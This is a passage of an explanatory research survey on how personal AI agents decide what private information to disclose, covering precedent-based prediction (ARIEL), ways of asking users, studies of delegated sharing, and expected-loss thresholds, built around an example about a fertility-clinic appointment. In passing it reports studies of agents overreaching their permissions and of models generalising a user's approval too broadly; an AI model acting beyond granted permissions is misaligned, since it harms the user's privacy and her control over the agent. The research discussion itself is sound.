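Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on answers from two earlier surveys, one by Abdi and colleagues about smart homes and one by Shvartzshnaider and colleagues about universities. For each of 500 people in the first survey and 302 in the second, they used 60 answers as precedents and tried to predict ten others. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores are F1 for approvals, which combines precision and recall.

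| What the model used | Smart home: F1 | Smart home: coverage | University: F1 | University: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of norms | 49.4 | 100% | 60.1 | 100% |
| Norms taken from the surveys | 59.1 | 100% | 38.5 | 100% |
| The person's precedents | 81.8 | 100% | 69.9 | 100% |
| Precedents, with the option to answer "undetermined" | 82.4 | 92% | 75.5 | 77% |
| ARIEL | 87.2 | 76% | 84.1 | 56% |

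Precedents helped far more than norms did, whichever method used them. ARIEL's advantage over plain precedents is harder to judge because ARIEL left many requests undecided, and the score excludes those. An agent that skips difficult requests should score higher even if its reasoning is no better.

Flemings and colleagues also report how well plain precedents did on only the requests that ARIEL decided, which allows a fairer comparison.

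| Survey and model | Precedents, all requests | Precedents, only requests ARIEL decided | ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart home, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.8 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| Smart home, GPT-5 | 79.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| Smart home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| University, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9 | 78.7 | 84.1 |
| University, GPT-5 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| University, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 84.0 |

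On the smart-home requests, nearly all of Gemini's improvement came from abstaining, and the rules added only 0.2 points. On the university requests, the rules added 5.4 of the 14.2 points Gemini gained. The paper's headline result is that ARIEL made 40.6% less error than GPT-5 on the university data when GPT-5 could answer "undetermined". But GPT-5 decided 2,961 of the 3,020 requests, while ARIEL decided only 1,603. On the requests that ARIEL decided, its lead over plain precedents was less than three points.

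The absence of a close precedent may be a better signal that the agent should ask the user than the model's own report that it is unsure. When GPT-5 was allowed to answer "undetermined", it did so for only 79 of the 5,000 smart-home requests. ARIEL left 1,190 undecided, and GPT-5 scored only 60.4 on these when it had to answer them from the precedents.

ARIEL also raised the smart-home score of a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, from 64.1 with plain precedents to 75.5. Flemings and colleagues don't report how much of this gain, if any, came from abstaining. A model that small could run on the user's own phone, so she wouldn't have to send a history of her private decisions to a company's servers.

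Another advantage is that the user can check the reasoning. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, criticises companies for offering AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests, since users can't always control the guardrails. An agent using ARIEL could tell the user that it left out the clinic because she had refused to tell a colleague. If she had refused because of an argument with the colleague, she could say so.

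These tests suit ARIEL better than real correspondence would. The same 15 types of data and the same few recipients recur throughout a vignette study, so many precedents differ from a new request in exactly one feature. In real correspondence, the fact, the recipient and the purpose usually all change at once. When the researchers reduced the number of precedents from 60 to 20, ARIEL's F1 score for approvals fell by only 3.4 points, but it decided far fewer requests, so a new user's agent would escalate most of the time.

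### Why writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy

Flemings and colleagues found that Gemini and GPT-5 were consistently worse at predicting people's decisions from precedents when the models explained their reasoning before answering.

In 14 of the 20 Gemini mistakes examined from the smart-home data, the model had treated two things as equivalent that the person had not. For instance, someone had approved sharing contacts with parents and close friends. The model wrote that housemates were a similar kind of recipient and that the person would therefore approve of them too, then based its answer on that reasoning. In another five, it found no precedent that fitted well and refused, when it should have answered "undetermined".

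Twenty mistakes by one model are a small sample, and newer models may reason better. But it is easy to imagine an agent making the same error in the clinic example. It might reason, "She told her sister, so she is open about her treatment," which sounds sensible but doesn't follow.

ARIEL made similar mistakes at a different stage. Of 20 errors the researchers examined, ten came from the rankings, often because someone such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the precedents. Five came from assigning a value to the wrong level, and in the other five the person's own answers conflicted.

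### Precedents that contradict each other

In one of those cases, a participant refused to share bank details with a banking app for making transactions, but approved sharing them with the same app when the question gave no purpose. Both ARIEL and plain prompting predicted a refusal. The participant may have made a mistake, as people do in long surveys, or the question may have brought a different situation to mind.

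Wijesekera and colleagues argue that when people refuse a phone app a permission and later allow it, the reversal reflects their actual preferences. They say such reversals occur nearly half the time in real use, and they object to an earlier study that discarded them as noise. In their own study, many people's answers depended on whether they could see that the app was running, which a record of only the app and the permission would have missed.

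When a user's earlier decisions seem to contradict each other, the agent should first look for a relevant difference it has overlooked. Suppose the user named the clinic to one client and refused to name it to another. If the first client phoned while she was in the waiting room, that may explain why she named it, and the refusal is the better guide.

If the agent can't explain the contradiction, ARIEL's majority vote is a doubtful way to settle it, because three approvals would outvote two refusals even for a fact as sensitive as fertility treatment. Flemings and colleagues mention escalating to the user instead whenever both approvals and refusals carry over. That seems better for anything the user would mind a client knowing, and the agent can then record what she says about the difference.

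An agent can also create contradictions by generalising too soon. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) discusses Janus, a system whose assistant turns a single permission decision into a broader rule. In tests with simulated users, a rule that suited one case didn't always fit a later one. Having people write the rules may not solve this. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

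### Preferences that change

Some contradictions arise because the user has changed her mind. She may have been open about the treatment when it began and become more guarded after the first attempt failed. ARIEL can't detect this, and its vote gives a two-year-old approval the same weight as a refusal from last week.

One remedy would be to give precedents less weight as they age. If a precedent loses half its weight every six months, ten approvals from two years ago count for 10 × 1/16, or about 0.6, so three recent refusals would easily outweigh them. But old decisions would lose weight even when the user hasn't changed her mind, so an agent should treat an old refusal as a reason to ask again, never as permission to share.

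Wijesekera and colleagues tested a model that updates after each new answer to follow changes in the user's preferences. It was correct on 93.8% of the most recent fifth of their data. But they collected the data over about six weeks, which is too short for many people's views to change much. Flemings and colleagues know of no public dataset that follows people's privacy preferences over time. They suggest that an agent should occasionally check with the user about a decision it could have made alone.

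The user also needs a way to correct the record herself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* finds that most commercial agents let people change or withdraw permissions they have already given, but that few research systems do. If an agent learns from precedents and the user withdraws her approval for the dentist email, the agent must also drop whatever it inferred from that approval about other appointments.

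### Users with no history

Other people's decisions are a poor substitute for the user's own. Wu and colleagues' system was right 66.9% of the time with no history. In the phone study, a model trained only on the other participants' answers had a median accuracy of 66.6% for someone new. Accuracy was 86.4% for people who allowed or refused nearly everything, but 56.2% for those whose answers depended on the circumstances, which is not much better than guessing.

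Flemings and colleagues did not test ARIEL on people with no earlier decisions to learn from. Since general norms did badly in the same experiments, the agent should treat its first guesses as tentative and ask more often at the start. Results from Liu and colleagues' assistant suggest that even three to five questions can help, at least for phone settings.

Under ARIEL's rules, some answers would also be much more useful than others. If the user says her sister may know about the clinic, the agent can infer only that people she trusts at least as much may know too. If she says even her sister must not be told, the refusal also applies to her colleagues and all her clients, whom she trusts less, provided the purpose is the same.

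## Asking users in ways that reveal their preferences

When neither norms nor precedents settle a case, the agent can use *elicitation*, which means learning a user's preferences by asking her questions or giving her choices. It can ask about clients and medical appointments in at least five ways.

| Form of question | In the meeting example | What the answer reveals | Cost to the user | How it can mislead |
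|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy | "May I share health information: always, ask first or never?" | Her default | A few seconds, once | She can't picture every case it will cover |
| Written rule | "Describe what clients may know about your health." | Her reasons and exceptions | Several minutes of thought | She may forget cases and later contradict the rule |
| Yes or no on one request | "May I tell this client you have a medical appointment?" | Her view of one message | A few seconds, every time | A "no" doesn't show what she would accept instead |
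| Choice among graded versions | "Which of these reasons should I give?" | How much detail she wants | Reading all the versions | She chooses only from what the agent offers |
| Edit to a draft | "Change anything you like before I send this." | Which words she objects to | Reading, and perhaps typing | She may not have read the words she left alone |

### Policies and written rules

Asking users to set a general policy can postpone most decisions instead of settling many cases with one answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people each set four rules for an agent, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

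The participants had some reason to hesitate. Before setting the rules, they had judged two example actions in each category, and in 66 of the 140 cases they gave the two examples different answers, so a single "allow" or "never" would have been wrong for one of them. The policies also did not clearly save time. Participants spent an average of 129 seconds on permissions, including setup, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved or refused each action individually, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

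A written rule includes only the exceptions the user thinks of. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared rules that people wrote with questions that GPT-4 asked them. The 388 participants had five minutes to convey their preferences about which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

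In the email task, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse with people's written rules than with no information about them, although this may have been noise. It predicted better after asking yes-or-no questions than with written rules in all three areas, though not always by a statistically clear margin, and participants generally found the questions less demanding. None of the tasks concerned privacy, but a privacy rule could fail in the same way. A user with a shellfish allergy who writes "never mention my health to clients" may not be thinking of a client who invites her to a seafood restaurant.

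### Questions about a particular message

Asking about one message spares the user from imagining future cases, but her answer may depend on when the agent asks. In the permissions study, participants said beforehand that they would never want the agent to take certain actions. When the agent asked permission for 56 of these actions during a simulated day, they approved 24. The day's events may have given them a good reason, or they may have stopped reading carefully. The agent can't tell from the two answers alone which one to follow.

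An edit is more precise. If the user deletes "medical" from a draft, the agent knows which word she objected to, but not why. The reason can matter. In *EgoVeil*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked ten people to record their daily lives with smart glasses and mark whatever they wanted to hide. One participant marked their own legs and explained that the legs were shaking, which they considered a bad habit. Without that explanation, a system might have learned to hide legs.

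The participants often marked only a small part of an object, such as the label on a pill bottle. They also went back to earlier recordings to mark things they had missed. An agent should therefore learn more from the words a user removes from a draft than from those she leaves in.

### Nine versions of the same disclosure

Asking a user to choose among graded versions shows where their limit lies. Guo and colleagues centered their study of 169 people, *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, on this kind of question. They have since revised the paper as *It's My Agent, Not Me* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

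Each of the 61 scenarios had nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of granularity and three of identifiability. In a scenario about a friend recovering from an abusive relationship, the least revealing message said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing one named the friend, Emily, as well as the park where she jogged and the organisation whose meeting she had attended.

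The researchers randomly assigned each participant to judge messages as the sender, the recipient or the subject of the information. They also told half the participants that the sender's AI agent was sharing the information. Each participant said yes or no to all nine messages in about ten scenarios.

This produced 1,681 sets of answers. Participants accepted all nine messages in 15% of the sets and none in 13%. In the remaining 72%, they accepted some and refused others, so a single yes-or-no question would not have shown which messages they accepted. The revised analysis leaves out one scenario because its materials contained an error, but the figures in this and the next table come from all 61 scenarios.

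Guo and colleagues estimated how each feature affected the log-odds of acceptance. A negative coefficient in this table means that acceptance fell faster as messages became more detailed or more identifying.

| What changes | Sender's own information | Someone else's information |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of identifiability when an AI agent, not a person, does the sharing | −0.991 | −0.560 |
| Effect of granularity when an AI agent, not a person, does the sharing | No clear change | No clear change |
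| Effect of identifiability for recipients, compared with senders | No clear change | +0.520 |
| Effect of granularity for recipients, compared with senders | +0.474 | No clear change |
| Effect of identifiability for people with a greater need for privacy | −0.153 | −0.238 |
| Effect of granularity as identifiability rises | No clear change | +0.342 |

The last row probably reflects a floor effect. Few people accepted a message that named someone else, so adding detail could not lower acceptance much further.

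People with a greater need for privacy were more wary of identifiers, but it was not clear that they accepted fewer messages overall. Age and attitudes to AI made no clear difference either.

### Why answers about human sharing may not apply to an agent

The first row of the table is the most important for an AI agent. When people shared their own information themselves, the coefficient for identifiability was 0.121, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When their agents did it, the coefficient was 0.121 − 0.991 = −0.870. With the standard coding for three ordered levels, moving from the lowest to the highest multiplies the odds of acceptance by:

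e^(−0.870 × √2) ≈ 0.29

If half of the senders would let their agent send the least identifying version, only about 23% would let it send the most identifying one. For messages people sent themselves, the same calculation gives a slight rise, from 50% to 54%.

Delegation also made people agree less with one another. Guo and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 to measure this agreement, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

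| Participant's role | When a person shares | When an AI agent shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Recipient | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Subject | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The drop was statistically clear for senders and recipients but not for subjects.

These results cast doubt on one of the agent's best sources of precedents, the emails that the user wrote before she had an agent. If she once told a client about a medical appointment, she was willing to tell the client herself, but she may feel differently about a program doing it for her. When the agent asks her about a disclosure, it should therefore specify who will send the message.

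The study can't show how many people would change their minds in this way, because no participant judged both human and AI sharing. Its least identifying messages were also sometimes artificial, because they could present people's own information as someone else's, as in "I know some Wikipedia editors have been…". An agent moving a meeting can't do that, since the client knows whose meeting it is. The agent can only change the amount of detail, and delegation had no clear effect on how people felt about that.

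### Choosing the next question

An agent that asked for nine judgements about every email would soon exhaust its user. Zhang and colleagues warn of "negotiation fatigue" and recommend research on choosing the most informative questions. Li and colleagues had stated the aim in 2023 as minimising a weighted sum:

α × (cost to the user) + β × (disagreement between the model's choices and hers)

They simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, but later researchers have calculated how informative each question would be.

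The usual starting point is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the agent thinks the user will say yes with probability p, the entropy of her answer is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The answer to a yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit if the agent considers both answers equally likely, but only about 0.29 bits if the agent is already 95% sure of the answer. Asking the user to choose among graded versions can provide more information. If there are five versions and the agent considers them equally likely, her choice provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

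The agent should also prefer questions that will settle many later cases. In this table, the probabilities and numbers of cases are invented.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Entropy | Similar cases expected this year | Entropy × cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I tell clients that you have a medical appointment? | 50% | 1.00 | 20 | 20.0 |
| May I tell clients that you are at a fertility clinic? | 5% | 0.29 | 20 | 5.7 |
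| May I tell the caterer that your sister is pregnant? | 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first question is the best use of the user's time. It is also in the middle of the scale, so if she says yes, the agent can assume vaguer reasons are acceptable too, and if she says no, it can rule out naming the clinic. The last column is only a rough ranking because it assumes that one answer applies equally well to every similar case. It also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do, and that harm may justify asking about the clinic despite the 5%.

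An uncertain answer isn't always informative. *BED-LLM* (2025), which presents a method for choosing questions, gives the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to find out which films they like. The answer is hard to predict, but it reveals nothing about films. The method therefore uses *expected information gain*, which subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew the person's preferences:

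gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given her preferences)

Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to be open or guarded with clients. An open user would accept "a medical appointment" 90% of the time and a guarded one 10% of the time. The answer is 50/50 overall, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the agent knew the user's type, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer would remain, so asking the question gains 0.53 bits of information about the type. A question about whether the user prefers Friday morning or afternoon may also be 50/50, but it gains no information about the type if open and guarded users answer it alike.

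*CLAIM* (2026) applies a similar idea to ambiguous requests in general. It generates several possible questions, simulates the user's answers, and chooses the question that would most reduce disagreement among several language models about how to respond. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) tested whether questions chosen for their information gain helped predict people's answers to other questions, which is close to what a personal agent needs to do. The method beat its two baselines on all three datasets.

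The order of questions also matters. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to ask general questions first, such as which genre someone likes best, and then ask about particular artists. An agent asking about privacy shouldn't start with a question so general that it covers only attitudes. "What may clients know about your appointments?" is a better first question than "How much do you value your privacy?"

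Wang and Zhang tested a simpler rule on their smart-glasses recordings. Their system scores two options for each part of an image, hiding it and keeping it visible, and asks the user when the scores are close. Among the 5% of decisions with the closest scores, the system would have been wrong 39.64% of the time without the user's help, compared with 15.94% for a random 5%.

Choosing questions this way made them about two and a half times as useful, but most questions still only confirmed what the system would have done anyway. The answers were taken from annotations participants had made earlier, so the test doesn't show how people would have reacted to being interrupted. A minute of video contained about 56 selected frames with 16 regions each, and asking about 5% of those regions could mean 46 questions.

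Guo and colleagues' data give some idea of how many answers an agent needs. *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used them to test how well language models predict a person's nine answers in a new scenario. GPT-5.4 was right 61.9% of the time with no history, 65.4% with one earlier scenario, 71.1% with four and 72.5% with six. Most of the improvement came from the first four scenarios. Each scenario supplied nine answers, so six scenarios meant 54 judgements, and the best model was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so a well-chosen set might have done better.

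### Wording the question about the meeting

The agent could ask for the user's decision at 9:50 on Thursday, ten minutes before the meeting, with "Yes, always" already selected:

> "Your ten o'clock client is waiting. Shall I explain that you have a medical appointment, so they don't feel let down? Yes, always / No"

This question pushes her towards yes because it mentions a benefit of disclosing but no risk, and she is probably in the waiting room with no time to think. "Yes, always" combines permission for this email with permission for all later ones. "No" is unclear because it could mean she wants a vaguer reason, no reason or no email at all.

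A better question would reach her on the day she accepts the appointment:

> "Thursday's appointment clashes with your ten o'clock client meeting. I can email the client from your account and suggest Friday. What reason should I give?"

The options would be "no reason", "a conflict", "a personal appointment", "a medical appointment" and "let me write it", with none selected in advance. The agent would then ask separately whether to use the same reason again, and for whom.

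The better question does not mention the clinic, because a notification would disclose it to anyone who can see her phone screen. The options also leave out the clinic, because the agent already expects her to reject naming it, and including it might make "a medical appointment" look like a moderate compromise. If she wants to name the clinic, she can write the message herself.

The wording is still not perfectly neutral, because people's choices can depend on the order of the options. The agent could reverse the list on another occasion and see whether her answer changes. It should also remember that her answer to "What reason should I give?" shows which version she prefers, whereas Guo and colleagues asked which versions people would accept. If she chooses "a personal appointment", she might still have accepted "a medical appointment".

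### Recording how far an answer reaches

Suppose the user chooses "a personal appointment" and says that the agent can use it again with this client. The agent could record her answer like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | The full wording, the options and their order |
| Answer | "A personal appointment", with no explanation |
| Information | An appointment at a fertility clinic |
| Recipient | This client |
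| Purpose | To move a meeting |
| Sender | The agent, writing from her account |
| Scope | Emails to this client about changes of time |
| Expiry | The end of the client's contract, or six months if sooner |

The full wording of scenarios and messages is worth keeping, because an entry that said only "medical: no" would lose much of what the agent had learned. In the CIDER test, GPT-5.4 was right 72.5% of the time when given the text of six earlier scenarios and their messages. Its accuracy fell to 68.7% with only each message's levels of granularity and identifiability, and to 65.9% with only the yes-or-no answers.

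The user should decide how widely an answer applies. *PrivacySIM* (2026) notes that participants in Wu and colleagues' study would share the same data, such as their location, with one app but not another, so the agent shouldn't assume that an answer about one client applies to all of them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, a system that reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its inputs.

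Even an explicit "always" may be unreliable. The ConLeash paper asked people how often they chose "Always Allow" just to stop a prompt from appearing. The agent can guard against this by starting with a narrow scope and offering a wider one only after several similar answers. The permissions study suggests a similar approach, such as a rule that allows messages to a familiar recipient but still requires approval for new ones. It also recommends one-off exceptions, so that an unusual case doesn't change the rule.

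If the scope of a user's answer isn't stated, a language model may apply the answer too broadly. In one CIDER case, GPT-5.4 predicted that a participant would accept all nine messages about their financial practices because they had been comfortable sharing their own information before, but they refused every one. Models also made the opposite mistake. Guo and colleagues examined 433 cases in which a model got all nine answers wrong, and in 261 of them the model had predicted nine refusals from someone who accepted every message.

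Setting an expiry date on a user's answer limits the damage if the answer no longer holds. It is often better to have the answer expire after an event, such as the end of her treatment or a new person taking over the client's account, because her views are more likely to change then. If she gave her answer when she reviewed every draft, the agent should also ask again before it starts sending emails without review.

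The agent also has to reconcile new answers with old ones. Wang and Zhang's system compares each new answer with the three most similar ones in its memory. A new answer that repeats an old one replaces it. If the context differs, the system keeps both. If the two conflict, the system follows the new answer and keeps the old one as an inactive record.

Letting a user's latest answer override her earlier one is sensible if she has changed her mind, but it also lets one hurried approval override a considered refusal. For a fact as sensitive as fertility treatment, the agent should first show her both answers and ask what changed. If she says she trusts this client more now, the agent should record that reason and leave her refusals for other clients in place.

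## Choosing whether to share, say less, ask or withhold

Suppose the agent has studied the norms and the user's past decisions but has not yet asked her anything. It estimates an 85% chance that she would approve of telling the client about "a medical appointment". Whether that is high enough to tell the client depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The rule

Let p be the probability that the user would endorse the disclosure. Let L be the loss from an unwanted disclosure and W the loss from an unwanted withholding. Sharing goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. The expected loss from withholding is pW. Sharing is therefore better when

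(1 − p)L < pW

Rearranging this gives the threshold used earlier for survey ratings:

p > L / (L + W)

Here p is a probability about one person, not the share of people who approve.

The agent can also ask. Suppose her answer is reliable, and let A be the loss from interrupting her and waiting for the answer. Asking is the best choice when A is smaller than both (1 − p)L and pW, which means p is between A/W and 1 − A/L. The agent should withhold if p is below that range and share if p is above it. If A is more than LW/(L + W), asking is never the best choice.

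In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz worked this out for office software that decides whether to offer help. He assigned a value to each of four outcomes, since the software may act or not and the user may want help or not. L and W are differences between those values. L is how much worse it is to act than to do nothing when the user doesn't want help, and W is how much worse it is to do nothing than to act when the user does.

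Horvitz's test program, LookOut, read the email that a user had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something, using a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. At a low probability LookOut did nothing, at a middling one it asked, and at a high one it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz pointed out that the thresholds should depend on the circumstances. The threshold for acting should rise when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and fall when she is in a hurry, because going without help does more harm then.

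LookOut's mistakes did little harm because the user could close the window, but an agent can't take back an email once a client has read it. Still, Horvitz's design principle of preferring "doing less" correctly when the software is unsure suits disclosure very well. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week and let her pick. Similarly, an agent writing to a client can give less detail when it is unsure how much the user would want to disclose.

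### The meeting in numbers

All the figures here are invented. If the agent gives the client no reason when the user would have wanted it to mention a medical appointment, the loss is W = 1. The loss from an unwanted mention of the appointment is L = 9, and the burden on her of being asked a question is A = 0.3.

| Option | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Say "a medical appointment" | 0.15 × 9 | 1.35 |
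| Propose Friday and give no reason | 0.85 × 1 | 0.85 |
| Ask the user | | 0.30 |
| Say "a conflict" | 0.01 × 1 + 0.2 | 0.21 |

For "a conflict", the agent assumes a 1% chance that she would object even to that, with a loss of 1 if she does. It adds 0.2 to the expected loss because the message is less informative and may seem slightly cold.

The threshold for sharing is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so an estimate of 85% isn't enough. An agent that could only share or withhold would leave the reason out. If it could also ask, it would interrupt her to do so. A vaguer wording has the lowest expected loss, but the agent can choose it only if it has thought of it. The agent shouldn't name the clinic. Even if an unwanted mention of the clinic were no worse for her than an unwanted "medical", a 5% chance of endorsement would make the expected loss 0.95 × 9, or 8.55.

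The best choice changes when the figures do:

| What changes | "A medical appointment" | No reason | Ask | "A conflict" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.21 | "A conflict" |
| p rises to 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.21 | "A medical appointment" |
| p rises to 0.98 and L to 30 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.21 | "A conflict" |
| L falls to 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.21 | "A medical appointment" |
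| The client has had two vague excuses already, so a third costs 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.51 | Ask |
| The same, but the user can't answer before the meeting (A = 2) | 1.35 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 0.51 | "A conflict" |
| p falls to 0.10 | 8.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.21 | No reason |

With L at 9, the agent should mention the medical appointment only if it is at least 97.7% sure. This is much stricter than 90% because sharing now has to be better than a good alternative.

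The result in the last row is partly an artefact. It gives "a conflict" the full 0.2 penalty for being uninformative, although a user who doesn't want the client to know more loses nothing by that. If the penalty applied only when she would have endorsed the fuller reason, the total for "a conflict" would be about 0.03, again the lowest. Small modelling choices like this can decide close cases, so an agent should be wary of relying on a small difference between options.

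The table also counts the loss from only one email. Suppose 20 similar clashes come up in a year. Saying "a conflict" every time gives an expected loss of 20 × 0.21, or 4.2. Asking once has a loss of 0.3. If she says yes, the agent can give the medical reason from then on without further loss. If she says no, which has a 15% chance, it goes back to "a conflict". The expected total is 0.3 + 0.15 × 4.2, or 0.93, so asking is clearly better over the year, provided her answer applies to all 20 cases. To avoid delaying the email, the agent can write "a conflict" today and ask her at a quieter moment, for an expected total of about 1.1.

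### Weighing usefulness against privacy

Horvitz returned to the problem a decade later with privacy as the cost. Krause and Horvitz (2010), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, asked which facts about a person a search engine should use to improve her results. For any set of facts S, they calculated

F(S) = U(S) − λC(S)

U is how much, in bits, the facts reduce uncertainty about which page she wants. C is the loss of privacy, which combines how sensitive the facts are with how easily someone could identify her from them. λ converts C into the same units as U.

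Each new fact tends to add less to the formula's search benefit than the one before, because it overlaps with information the engine already has. But it tends to add more to the privacy loss. Krause and Horvitz give the example of learning a searcher's gender, which halves the number of people she could be. This reveals almost nothing about who she is when there are a billion candidates, but identifies her when there are only two.

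To measure usefulness and identifiability, the researchers used 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers and described the searchers by 31 attributes, such as age group, occupation and whether they had visited health websites. To set λ, they ran a survey that received 1,451 responses. People rated how sensitive it would be to reveal their location at levels from region down to street address. They also said how much a search engine would have to improve before they would share information at each level of sensitivity. The researchers counted a doubling of performance as one bit, which let them convert a loss of privacy into bits of usefulness and gave a λ of about 5.12.

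With that value, their method chose seven attributes, including age group and whether the person had made the same search before. These reduced uncertainty by about 1.4 bits. When attributes were added without regard for privacy, the reduction levelled off at roughly 1.92 bits after 14 attributes, so half as many gave almost three-quarters of the benefit. The seven scored 0.83 on the combined measure. All the demographic attributes together scored 0.3, and a full list of the person's interests scored −1.73, because the exact combination was often enough to single the person out. The method picked occupation early but later dropped it, because people considered it sensitive and the other attributes already provided most of the same information.

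The value of λ wouldn't carry over to a client. Krause and Horvitz distributed their survey within Microsoft and told people that the search engine would use the information for one query and then discard it, whereas a client would remember what the agent disclosed. The harm from disclosure would still accelerate as the client learned more. A client learns very little from one "medical appointment", but a third within a month suggests a serious illness or a course of treatment. An agent would miss this if it used L = 9 for every email, so it needs to record what each recipient already knows and raise L as the combined details reveal more.

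### What makes a disclosure costly

L is higher because nobody can take a disclosure back. If the agent wrongly withholds a reason, it can usually send it the next day, and then the only harm is from the delay. Lowering W from 1 to 0.3 to reflect this raises the threshold for sharing from 90% to about 97%.

Silence can be irreversible too. Suppose the agent is booking dinner and thinks there is only a 60% chance that the user would want the restaurant to know about her severe nut allergy. If an unwanted mention costs 1 and a wrongly withheld one costs 100, the threshold is 1/101, and the agent should mention the allergy even if it thinks she would very probably object. A general preference for saying nothing would be dangerous here. (Asking would be better still if she is within reach.)

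Other people's interests fit the formula less easily. If the agent names the clinic, the client also learns something about the user's husband, who on Petronio's theory is a co-owner of the information. One could add a term for him. Let q be the probability that he would agree and M his loss if he wouldn't. The expected loss from naming the clinic is then

(1 − p)L + (1 − q)M

If q is 0.5 and M is 9, his part of the loss is 4.5, even if the user is 99% likely to approve. Asking her would settle p but might not change q, unless she has talked to him about it.

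Weighing his loss against her benefit is debatable, because it implies that a large enough benefit to her would justify exposing him. Many people would say that he has a right to be consulted, which her convenience can't outweigh. For an everyday email, the two views lead to the same behaviour, because the agent can nearly always find a wording that leaves him out. The views conflict when the user needs something important, such as medical leave, and can't get it without revealing his condition. Under either view, the agent shouldn't settle that case by itself.

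The recipient's power over the user also matters. A hairdresser who hears about a medical appointment can do little with the information, so L might be 1 and the threshold 50%. The client can decline to renew a contract. An employer choosing whom to promote can do more damage, and the user may never learn why she was passed over, which makes the harm hard to contest. If L is 49 for the employer, the agent needs to be 98% sure. This fits Warin and colleagues' finding that people wanted an assistant to give less detail in front of their boss than in front of an equally close partner. Power can also raise W, though. A manager who is entitled to a reason for an absence may punish a vague one, so the agent should ask the user more often, because either mistake could do serious harm.

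### Unreliable probabilities and incomparable losses

The rule needs a reliable p, which agents don't have. Wu and colleagues' system got about one decision in seven wrong even with a fairly long history to learn from. Overconfidence does the most damage when p is high. If an agent reports 98% when the true figure is 90%, it will calculate an expected loss of 0.18 for saying "a medical appointment". The correct figure is 0.90, more than four times the expected loss for saying "a conflict". Developers can measure this error by comparing predictions with what users endorse, but a new user's agent has to act before anyone has collected that evidence.

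A partial remedy is to use a range for p. If the agent can only place p between 0.6 and 0.95, mentioning the medical appointment has an expected loss of 0.45 to 3.60, and giving no reason has one of 0.60 to 0.95. The expected loss stays at 0.30 for asking and 0.21 for saying "a conflict", because neither depends on p. This is a good reason to say less or ask whenever the agent doubts its estimate. The 1% chance that she would object to "a conflict" is also a guess, but it would have to be about 10% for asking to be as good.

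Horvitz also allowed designers or users to choose the thresholds directly, without putting a number on their losses. LookOut's users could set the probability at which it would ask and the probability at which it would act. These thresholds work well only if the software estimates probabilities accurately.

A harder objection is that embarrassment in front of a client, a husband's privacy and ten seconds of reading have no common unit. The rule needs only the ratios between L, W and A, because multiplying all three by the same number doesn't change its result. The agent could ask the user how many slightly cold emails would be as bad as one client learning about her health, and an answer of nine would make L/W equal to 9. A rough answer is often enough. With p at 0.85, "a conflict" is a better choice than "a medical appointment" for any L above 1.4, so the agent doesn't need to know whether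 L is 5 or 50.

Some people won't name a ratio. Krause and Horvitz let respondents say that they would never share information at a given level of sensitivity, however good the search engine became. For such people, they describe a version of their method that limits the privacy cost and maximizes usefulness within that limit. The user could likewise tell her agent that clients must never hear about the clinic. The agent would remove that option before doing any arithmetic and apply the rule to the others. This seems the better design for the few facts a person feels strongly about, and it also prevents a badly estimated p from overriding the user's prohibition.

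### When a vague answer misleads

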